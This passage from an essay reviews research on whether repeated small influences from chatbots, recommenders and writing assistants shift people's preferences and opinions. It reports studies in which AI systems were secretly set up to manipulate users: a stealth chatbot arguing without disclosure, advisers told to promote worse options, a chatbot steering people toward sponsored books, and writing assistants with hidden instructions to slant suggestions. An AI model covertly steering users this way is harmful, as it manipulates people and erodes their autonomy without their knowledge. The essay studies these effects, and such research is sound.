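If the individual parts are unrelated, averaging across k systems shrinks them by a factor of about √k. With individual parts of about 0.02 SD a week, the average across four systems is typically about 0.01 SD. The shared part doesn't shrink at all. A shared push of 0.01 SD a week, at a weekly retention of 0.95, adds up to about 0.19 SD in a year however many systems she uses. If she uses only one chatbot, she also gets all of its individual bias. Competitors may offset that bias in the national average by moving other people, but this doesn't reduce its effect on her.

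The shared part of these influences could come from whoever controls the systems, as well as from similar training. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the best AI, its suppliers can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. But it makes an exception for state control over AI development, which could build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology.

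Small influences also cancel out best when someone pushes back. Immigration policy has organised campaigns on both sides, but nobody campaigns for folk music or for shorter, cooler emails. With preferences like these, the only resistance may come from the person being influenced, and she may resist a machine less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In earlier pilot studies, many people had described AI as having a fixed position or no real opinion, so there seemed little point in trying to convince it.

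Chen and colleagues found no such difference in 2025, when their chatbot presented itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. The topic may explain this, though neither team tested that explanation. Most Americans have heard the objections to a policy on immigrants' college fees many times and can raise them with any opponent, but few know many objections to running in the evening or have friends who would offer any.

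## The view that changing a preference is not in itself a harm

Even if small influences do accumulate, and the woman ends the year listening to different music, writing warmer emails and thinking less of her brother, it doesn't follow that anyone has harmed her. She probably acquired her taste for folk in much the same way, one song at a time, from a parent's records or a friend at university, and nobody asked her to approve it. Anyone who objects to this year's drift but not to the earlier one has to explain the difference.

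Economists argued about this long before recommenders existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith held that producing more goods can't be urgent if production also creates the wants that the goods satisfy. Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 article, which appears in DiLorenzo's collection *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, with the probable exceptions of food, shelter and sex, but denied that a learned want matters less. He argued that Galbraith's reasoning would make literature worthless, since nobody wanted novels before there were any, and some pupils like poetry only because their teachers worked to make them like it.

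The philosopher Arrington also denied that a desire must be innate to be a person's own, according to course notes on his *Advertising and Behavior Control*. He suggested that a desire is hers if she identifies with it and accepts it. By that standard, the woman's new taste in music is as much her own as the old one, provided she is happy with it. A separate dispute is whether her approval should count when the same influence may have produced it.

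### Preferences that people assemble when asked

The objection to drift is easiest to understand when a system replaces a person's settled preference. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt that people always have one. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, people work out their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", and the result depends partly on how the question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic's edited book *The Construction of Preference* adds that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

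The classic evidence comes from gambling. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their studies on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where they offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 chance of gaining 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of losing 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 chance of gaining 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of losing 5 chips | 9 chips |

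Participants first chose which bet they would rather play and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. A researcher who had asked only one of the questions could have taken the answer for the person's real preference.

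Some economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. People may therefore have more consistent preferences about choices they make often and can learn from, such as what to eat for lunch, than about rare ones, such as which career to pursue or whether to have surgery.

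This research is also a problem for the per-interaction test. Saghai's criterion of easy resistance presupposes an existing preference, so it won't apply to many suggestions if people form many of their preferences only when a suggestion arrives.

People still appear to have some settled preferences. The two bets were worth the same on average, so choosing between them was a close call, whereas someone who has played folk for twenty years very likely has a view about it before a speaker suggests something else. Simon and colleagues (2008) also found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to baseline within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes, which suggests that they had stable preferences beforehand. The finding also limits what the casino result can show about drift, because a preference formed for one decision may not last until the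 next.

### No neutral baseline

Even where a person has settled preferences, it is unclear how a system could avoid influencing them. A music recommender has to play some track first. If it plays the most popular one, it favours hits, and if it plays the newest, it favours musicians who release a lot. If a listener switches it off, she still has the radio or the records she already owns, which also affect what she comes to like. Never playing her ambient music would make her less likely to acquire a taste for it. Kanwal and Tran conclude that no design is neutral, because each makes some actions easier and others harder.

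Carroll and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a baseline against which to measure a recommender's influence. Ideally, they would have used the preferences a person would develop if she could see and absorb everything in the catalogue. Since nobody can do that, they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes "natural" shifts. In their simulation, users' preferences drifted even with the random recommender, and in the opposite direction from those of users whose recommenders were optimized for engagement. So a user whose tastes never changed would count as unaffected when measured against her starting preferences, but as shifted when measured against the natural drift.

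Keeping a user's preferences stable can be harder than changing them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users whose existing preferences affect how they respond to each item. A recommender can please such a user just by finding out roughly which half of the range of tastes she falls in and repeatedly recommending any one item from that half. To keep her preferences close to where they started, it needs a purpose-built algorithm, knowledge of her initial preferences and a sufficiently varied catalogue.

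Most people wouldn't want a system to keep their preferences fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and who she is. An assistant that held her to her current values might keep her from having such experiences. Carroll and colleagues likewise don't want a recommender that actively tries to keep its users' preferences static.

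Every ranking has some influence, but rankings can differ in how much and in which direction. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that maximised long-run engagement did worse than the step-by-step one when judged by users' initial preferences. It also did worse, scoring −1.09 against 2.01, when judged by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. A designer who can't find a neutral ranking can still reject one that looks bad against every reasonable baseline.

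### Learning and other causes of drift

Some drift is just learning. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she finds out which one will win. She now prefers that ticket, but she still fundamentally wants the same thing, a winning ticket. They call this a derived change and contrast it with a fundamental one, in which a person comes to want something different for reasons other than new information. Kanwal and Tran report a real case of derived change from their earlier research. Students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken ideas, and correcting those ideas changed the preferences.

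A listener who discovers that she likes jazz has also learned something, in her case about herself, and few people would want to protect her from that. Drift is much more worrying when no new information or experience explains the change. The woman's view of her brother may be an example, if the chatbot has told her nothing new about him. Even then, a friend who says "he does take advantage of you" may be offering an insight without any new facts.

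Usage data often can't separate these cases. Suppose a listener would enjoy folk at 6 out of 10 and ambient music at 7, but she has hardly heard any ambient music and expects to enjoy it at only 4. She gives this first guess as much weight as ten tracks and averages in her enjoyment of each new one. After n ambient tracks her estimate is:

expected enjoyment = (10 × 4 + n × 7) / (10 + n) = 4 + 3n / (10 + n)

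The estimate reaches 6 after 20 tracks, and from then on she picks ambient music over folk. A second listener always knows exactly how much she will enjoy a track. Her enjoyment of ambient music is only 4 at first, but hearing it raises her enjoyment along the same curve, to 4 + 3n / (10 + n) after n tracks, so she also switches after 20 tracks. If both listeners choose whatever they expect to enjoy more, their logs will be identical, although the first has found out what she already liked and the second has come to like something new.

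Asking the two listeners to rate each track as they heard it would reveal the difference, because the first would give 7s from the start and the second's ratings would climb from 4. Few people rate every song, though, and a recommendation can itself affect the rating. More sophisticated modelling of the logs doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues infer preferences by assuming a particular link between what users want and what they choose, and they acknowledge that by "preference" they mean only whatever explains a user's current behaviour. Their method would infer the same preferences for both listeners throughout.

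A person's answers can also change for no good reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were difficult. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because their attention wandered. Nobody was trying to persuade them, so a study of drift needs a comparison group to show that an AI system caused any change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based on choices alone are poorly suited to explaining how and why people's moral preferences change.

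### Which influences are acceptable

The main objection to this view is that it excuses too much. Members of a cult also acquire new wants from teachers and friends, usually in small steps, and nobody can point to a neutral upbringing they would otherwise have had. If those facts are enough to show that a recommender system's influence is harmless, they show the same about a cult's. The argument does refute the claim that changing someone's preferences is always a harm, but anyone who uses it to defend a particular influence also needs to explain which ways of changing people are acceptable.

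In his reply to Galbraith, Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and consumers also learn from one another's example. An advertiser in 1961 showed everyone the same advertisement, whereas a chatbot can adapt what it writes to one person every evening for a year. That makes Hayek's condition less far-fetched now, but showing that a chatbot meets it would still take evidence of large, lasting effects.

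Another possible criterion is whether the person permitted the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people have preferences about what changes their preferences. They generally welcome self-development, in which they seek knowledge or experience and change as a result. Manipulation, on this account, is a deliberate change by someone else without the person's permission, and it can work even on a person who understands how it works. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't make an influence acceptable. But much of the drift that recommenders might cause is neither self-development nor manipulation, since users didn't seek it and nobody at the company intended it.

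Slovic describes a similar difficulty in medicine. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that a doctor who explains treatment options helps to construct the patient's preferences, and can't simply provide the facts and defer to the patient's wishes. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rule for telling when help becomes domination. Slovic suggests that doctor and patient weigh the reasons for each option together, so that the patient has a rationale for the choice. A chatbot could in principle do the same, but a music recommender that only plays tracks gives the listener no reasons to weigh.

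Kanwal and Tran accept most of the case for this view but still want the influence governed. They call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable", and note that schools deliberately teach tolerance and public health campaigns try to stop people wanting to smoke. They worry that once a system helps to form what people want, satisfying those wants is no longer good evidence that the system serves people well, because it may have produced the wants itself. They therefore hold designers responsible for how preferences form as well as for outcomes, and propose formal limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences. The requirements would be lighter for a system with slight, passing effects than for one that is persistent and personal.

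They also admit that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements. A rule that keeps people's preferences close to what they would have been without the system would preserve addictions as well as friendships, so someone has to make a moral judgement about the baseline too.

Under these criteria, some of the woman's three changes are easier to defend than others. If she asked the speaker for something new and now enjoys ambient music, there is little to object to. She used the email assistant to save time and never asked it to make her sound warmer, though she may not mind. The change in how she sees her brother is the hardest to defend, especially if the chatbot would have agreed just as readily if she had praised him.

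## Do repeated messages add up?

The retention model gives every influence the same strength, however many came before it, but the fortieth message may in fact have less effect than the first. When the woman's chatbot first suggests that her brother takes advantage of her, she has something new to think about. After weeks of similar replies, she may believe it more firmly, but she may also have stopped noticing them or begun to defend him.

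### Three shapes

A dose-response curve plots the total effect against the amount of influence, which in research on repetition is usually the number of messages. If the curve is additive, each message adds as much as the last. If it saturates, each message adds less than the one before, and the total levels off or rises more and more slowly. The curve can also rise and then fall, because later messages undo some of the effect of earlier ones.

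Suppose the first message moves someone by 0.10 SD in every case. In the saturating column below, each message adds 80% as much as the one before. In the last column, each adds 0.02 SD less than the one before, so the seventh and later messages push the person back.

| Messages | Additive | Saturating | Rising then falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 3 | 0.30 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.24 SD |
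| 5 | 0.50 SD | 0.34 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 10 | 1.00 SD | 0.45 SD | 0.10 SD |

After three messages, two of the columns are identical and the third is only slightly higher. A researcher who stopped there would need several thousand people in each group to recognise simple addition, and couldn't tell the other two shapes apart. This limits the older literature on the illusory truth effect, since almost all earlier studies used three repetitions or fewer, as Hassan and Barber (2021) note in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*.

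A curve can flatten for two different reasons. In the retention model, fading flattens it. But it would also flatten with perfect retention if each message closed a fixed share of the gap between her view and the view it promotes. If the gap is L and the share is a, then:

total after n messages = L(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

Writing ρ for 1 − a and δ for aL turns this into the retention formula, so the two explanations predict the same curve. They differ in what happens after the messages stop, when the shift shrinks if fading caused the plateau but persists if she has arrived at the promoted view. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a count of messages and a final attitude score.

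### Hearing the same thing again

Psychologists first studied the simplest kind of repetition, the same words repeated several times. In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979), students heard a recorded argument up to five times in succession. According to a university teaching summary, *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, the 193 participants in the second experiment sat in language-laboratory cubicles with headphones and listened one, three or five times to an argument for spending more on their university. Some heard that this would cost them nothing, and others that tuition would rise by $70 a quarter. All of them then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and spent three minutes writing down what they had been thinking.

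Students' agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell, whichever version they heard. An earlier experiment, which also included people who heard no message, produced the same pattern. The lists of thoughts suggest that this happened because students raised fewer objections after moderate repetition and more after further repetition. Unrelated thoughts increased throughout. The number of arguments students could recall was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few hearings gave people time to appreciate the case, after which they grew bored or felt pushed and turned against it.

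This is good evidence for a curve that rises and falls, but participants heard an identical recording repeatedly, with one hearing directly after another, which few people experience outside a laboratory. Advertisements are a little closer to ordinary life. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled many experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Remembering a message is therefore a different outcome from being persuaded by it, and only persuasion bears on drift.

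Repetition affects statements of fact differently from arguments. People tend to judge a statement they have met before as more truthful than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated information is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber showed participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, ratings of truth kept rising along a logarithmic curve, so each new repetition added less than the one before. On such a curve, every tripling of exposures adds the same amount, so the tenth through twenty-seventh exposures together raise belief only as much as the second and third. The effect also shrinks as the delay between repetitions grows, though Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) still found it at all four delays they tested.

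No decline appeared even at 27 exposures, perhaps because a trivia statement gives people little to argue with. How much thought they give a message seems to matter too. Claypool and colleagues (2004) contrast Cacioppo and Petty's explanation with experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who found that people analyse a repeated persuasive message less closely than a new one. In *The impact of repetition-induced familiarity on agreement with weak and strong arguments*, a second viewing made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive when people paid little attention to the content. Someone who half-reads a chatbot's replies might never get as far as raising objections. But participants in those studies saw an argument at most twice, so the results don't show what twenty viewings would do.

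A chatbot seldom repeats itself word for word. It can defend the same position with a new example each time, which should delay tedium, the main reason agreement eventually fell in Cacioppo and Petty's study. The saturation Hassan and Barber found may be harder to avoid, because new wording can't make an already familiar claim much more familiar.

### Eight weeks with a stealth chatbot

The most direct test of repeated AI persuasion in ordinary use is a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). The experiment was preregistered, which means that Kalla filed the plan before seeing the results. Kalla is a political scientist who also worked on the immigration experiments described earlier.

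Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's prior view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third group also had the unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

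Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. On a two-answer question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The median person would move past about 1% of the population in the first case and 14% in the second.

The gap is too large for differences in timing to explain. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect presumably had less time to fade than that of an argument from the first week. But on Chen and colleagues' broader index of immigration attitudes, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks (0.206 of an initial 0.363 points). If the overt conversation's effect faded at the same rate, about 0.2 SD would remain after five weeks, still six times the stealth effect.

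The smaller figure is also uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, but the true effect of the stealth chatbot could still be zero or perhaps twice the estimate. It is very unlikely to be near 0.36 SD.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This seems right for public opinion, where the reason for the weak effect hardly matters, but what we can conclude about accumulation depends on that reason. Either people met the stealth arguments many times and the effects didn't add up, or the policy seldom came up and there were few effects to accumulate.

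The same average is compatible with very different effects on the people who received an argument. By Zaller's two-step formula, the average effect on those people is 0.034 SD divided by the share of participants the chatbot argued with:

| Share it argued with | Average effect on them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

The stealth chatbot would have been about as persuasive per person as the overt conversation if it had a chance to persuade only 10% of people, but weak if it had a chance to persuade all of them.

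Suppose instead that the policy came up once a week for everybody. Chen and colleagues' index implies that about 89% of an effect remains after each week. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later, which implies a lower weekly figure of roughly 80%. With either rate, eight weekly arguments would add up to four to six times the effect of one, so each must have moved people by only 0.006 to 0.008 SD, around a fiftieth of what the overt conversation achieved. If the arguments continued indefinitely, the total would level off at about 0.04 to 0.06 SD. If nothing faded, a year at the same pace would produce about 0.22 SD. Eight weeks is too short to distinguish slow accumulation from a plateau by the final result alone.

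To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know how many arguments each participant received, when they received them, and how long the arguments were. If the typical participant received a dozen and still moved by only 0.034 SD, that would be strong evidence against accumulation for this kind of message. If most participants received one or none, we would learn how rarely policy comes up in ordinary chatbot use, but little about repetition.

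Comparing users by those counts could mislead, because people who often talk about economic policy probably care more about it, which may make them harder or easier to persuade. A fairer comparison would match them with people in the unmodified group who raised the topic equally often. Even this could mislead, because an argumentative chatbot may cause some users to drop the subject and others to return to it. It would be better to randomly assign how often the chatbot argues, for instance every time the topic comes up with some users and every fourth time with others. One trial of companion chatbots varied both dose and exposure.

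### Why a policy may not stand for a taste

Someone who seldom mentions economic policy to a chatbot may talk to it about her family every evening, and a smart speaker makes a suggestion with every track it plays. So AI systems are much more likely to have enough opportunities to influence many other preferences than to influence political views. People also have less practice defending their tastes than their politics.

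The direction of the push also matters. Kalla's chatbot argued against what each person already thought, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with the user. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, found that the two directions aren't equally effective. In four experiments with 782 people, participants chose character traits to match strangers' faces, first alone and then with suggestions presented as an AI's. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that went against stereotypes effectively reversed the original bias, though less of their influence carried through to people's choices. Participants could see the suggestions as they answered, so the experiments show how readily people went along with them, not how much the influence would build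 up.

One conversation can shift consumer choices a lot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 participants pick an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They secretly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that is closer to the woman's evenings. Its 233 participants rated four ways of handling an everyday decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options. In decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy, preference for a worse option rose by up to 38 percentage points. It rose by up to 20 points in emotional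 situations, such as a fight with a close friend, where the worse options included avoidance and venting without reflection. Between 76% and 87% of participants called the misleading advisers helpful.

All of these results measure how large an effect a single session can have. They are a good reason not to apply Kalla's 0.034 SD to tastes or family quarrels, but they don't show that such effects accumulate. A preference someone forms on the spot about fitness trackers may be gone within days.

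### Three hundred judgements from a biased partner

A laboratory experiment can remove the doubt about whether the influence reached people, because the researchers control how often people encounter it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports such an experiment, using a partner that only gave its answers and never argued for anything.

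The researchers began with 50 people, who saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the 100 arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this slight bias came from the first block of trials, and it shrank with practice. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

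The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. A learner that can't predict individual answers well can still be right slightly more often by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the program on random labels, of which 53% were "more sad". The program then answered "more sad" every time. Training on accurate labels with the same 3% bias produced a bias of only 3%.

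A new group of 50 people then did 150 trials alone, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time, followed by 300 trials with the program. In these they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. When the program disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the program's also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first 50 of the 300 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. The participants had learned the program's bias and were applying it in their own judgments.

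Other groups of 50 did the same task with answers from people in place of the program, or with a false label on the source:

| Who gave the answers | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Switched after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
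| People | Another person | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | No significant rise | 11% |

The human partners were also much less biased than the AI, calling only about 55% of arrays sad, so comparing only the top and bottom rows would exaggerate what is special about AI. The middle rows separate the effect of the label from the effect of the answers. The same program had about half the effect when participants thought it was a person, and participants picked up the mild bias in human answers only when they believed the answers came from an AI. Immediate deference depended mostly on the label, while the bias that built up over time depended on both the label and the answers.

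The growth also appeared in a second task, in which people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right and an algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. In the main experiment, 120 people completed 30 trials with the algorithm, and their own overestimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Another 50 people completed five blocks with it. Their bias averaged 5 points above its starting level and grew by about 1 point per block. Both groups gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

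An accurate algorithm, by contrast, made people's own estimates more accurate, and the improvement also grew from block to block. The biased and accurate algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

Over this range the growth looks close to additive. Both increases fitted a straight line, but that doesn't show whether growth was about to slow. In the face task it probably was, because by the last block people had covered roughly three quarters of the distance between their original rate and the program's 65%, and they had little further to go if they were learning to match it. In the dots task they were still far below the algorithm's 25 points. A program with a fixed bias therefore limits how far people will follow it. That limit could move if developers retrained the program on its users' newly biased answers, as music services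 retrain on listening data. Glickman and Sharot ran the sequence only once, from people to program to new people, so they didn't test how far repeated rounds would move people.

The experiments also don't show whether the learned bias lasts, because the trials followed one another quickly and left very little time for it to fade. The tasks also had correct answers, so participants had a sensible reason to learn from a partner they believed was good at the tasks.

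In another experiment, this time on a social judgement, participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, which were shown three at a time for a second and a half. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32% to 38%, with no such rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead. This extends the effect to a widely used system, but with only one measurement before the pictures and one after, the experiment can't show how the effect changed as people saw more of them.

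The spacing of the influences may explain much of the difference between Glickman and Sharot's results and Kalla's. At a weekly retention rate of 0.89, weekly arguments can add up to at most about nine times the effect of a single argument, and daily arguments to about sixty times. With daily arguments, even an effect of 0.006 SD, the lower of the two estimates for Kalla's chatbot if the policy came up weekly, would approach 0.37 SD, about the same as the effect of the overt conversation. This assumes that the hundredth reply about the woman's brother moves her as much as the first, and the research on familiar statements is a good reason to expect later replies to have less effect.

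## Does writing with a biased assistant change the writer's views?

People can treat a chatbot's opinion as somebody else's when they read it, but if they accept an AI's suggested text in an email, they send it under their own name. If people come to believe what they write, an assistant that favours one side of an issue could change their views without anyone openly trying to persuade them.

### Six minutes with a one-sided assistant

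*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that writing with a biased assistant can change the writer's views on a public issue. The researchers showed 1,506 Americans a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and asked them to reply in at least five sentences. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept the suggestion word by word, request another, or ignore it.

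The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society (for half of the assisted writers) or why it is bad (for the other half). At first, when someone argued strongly for the opposite side, the suggestions agreed with the writer, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent raters later judged that 86% of a sample of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

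People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favored as people who wrote without it. Most did not let the assistant write their post. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and about one in four accepted none of its suggestions. The effect was larger among people who finished quickly, so convenience explains part of it, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

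Participants then answered a survey. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 SD the other way. Both effects are small by the usual convention, but the task took only about six minutes. The shift in what people wrote was much larger, about 0.5 SD, so a person's writing can change more than her views do. The woman's more effusive emails are therefore weak evidence that she feels warmer towards the people she writes to.

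Assisted writers already leaned towards the assistant's side in their first sentence, and the gap stayed roughly the same to the end of the post. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant did not persuade people mainly through arguments, which should have had a gradual effect. But the sentence-by-sentence measure covers only the text, and the researchers measured attitudes only once, at the end. Steadily slanted suggestions would produce a steady slant in the writing even if the writer's attitude were changing gradually.

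Most participants did not notice the bias. When the assistant supported their view, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it opposed their view, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Participants also judged its influence on them poorly. About a third of those who shared the assistant's opinion thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those who didn't.

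The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, in case stating a view made people stick to it, so they asked afterwards what participants had thought before taking part. These recollections had shifted too, by 0.14 SD, a minor result that may matter more for drift. Someone who compares her present view with the one she remembers would therefore notice only part of the change, and a study that uses people's memories as a baseline would underestimate drift.

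### Five issues and a warning

Social media was a convenient topic because few people have entrenched views about it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on more contentious issues, with 2,582 people.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is typical of such scales, the shift was nearly 0.4 SD, roughly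 twice that in the earlier experiment.

Another group saw the same arguments as a fixed list before they started writing. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the assistant did more than tell people things they hadn't considered. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, likewise concludes that the added information does not fully explain the influence. But the comparison doesn't isolate the act of writing, because the assistant's suggestions also arrived one at a time, while people were thinking, and fitted what they had just typed. Any of those differences could have made the suggestions more effective than a list.

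About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Since people choose whether to accept suggestions, those who accepted nothing may already have differed from the others. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less from it, so the refusers probably included a larger share of opponents of testing than the control group did. That would make the shift among them look smaller than it was. This result is a problem for a per-interaction test, because the assistant influenced people who refused every suggestion.

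In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each person's later answer with their earlier one. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of unaided writers did not move. The effect is therefore not limited to one issue or one political direction.

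The researchers also expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have helped against misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they had explicitly warned people to be careful because the AI was biased. Most people exposed to the biased suggestions, roughly three-quarters according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, called them reasonable and balanced.

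A notice describing the AI's values may do more. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), researchers showed some participants a profile of an AI's values before they wrote with it, in some cases next to a profile of their own. These participants relied on the AI less as a result. It is doubtful that this would also protect their opinions, since people in the standardised testing experiment who took none of the suggested words still changed their views.

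### How suggestions displace a writer's own ideas

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while writing with a biased assistant by giving 19 people the social media task. Immediately afterwards, they played each person a recording of the session, pausing it to ask what the person had been thinking when a suggestion appeared or when they accepted one. They also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment, 829 of which involved an assistant.

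People usually start writing by searching their memory for something to say. The interviewed participants did this too, recalling friends they had made online or a relative's political quarrels. But the assistant offered a suggestion whenever they paused typing, and people pause to think. One participant was still working out a sentence when a suggestion appeared. Another, a trained writer, said they stopped thinking about the post and read the assistant's sentence instead, and began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

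The writer then had to decide whether she agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than thinking of something herself. Many people accepted any sentence that they broadly agreed with or that at least didn't contradict their argument, and some trusted a suggestion more because it was well written. They made the sentence their own by replacing a word or adding an example from their lives, but seldom changed the underlying point. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because writers form their ideas in response to what the assistant offers.

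The logs fit this account. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions. Writers with the positive assistant wrote more about topics such as global connections, while those with the critical assistant wrote more about topics such as addiction and bullying. Because the assistants were assigned at random, this difference is good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about.

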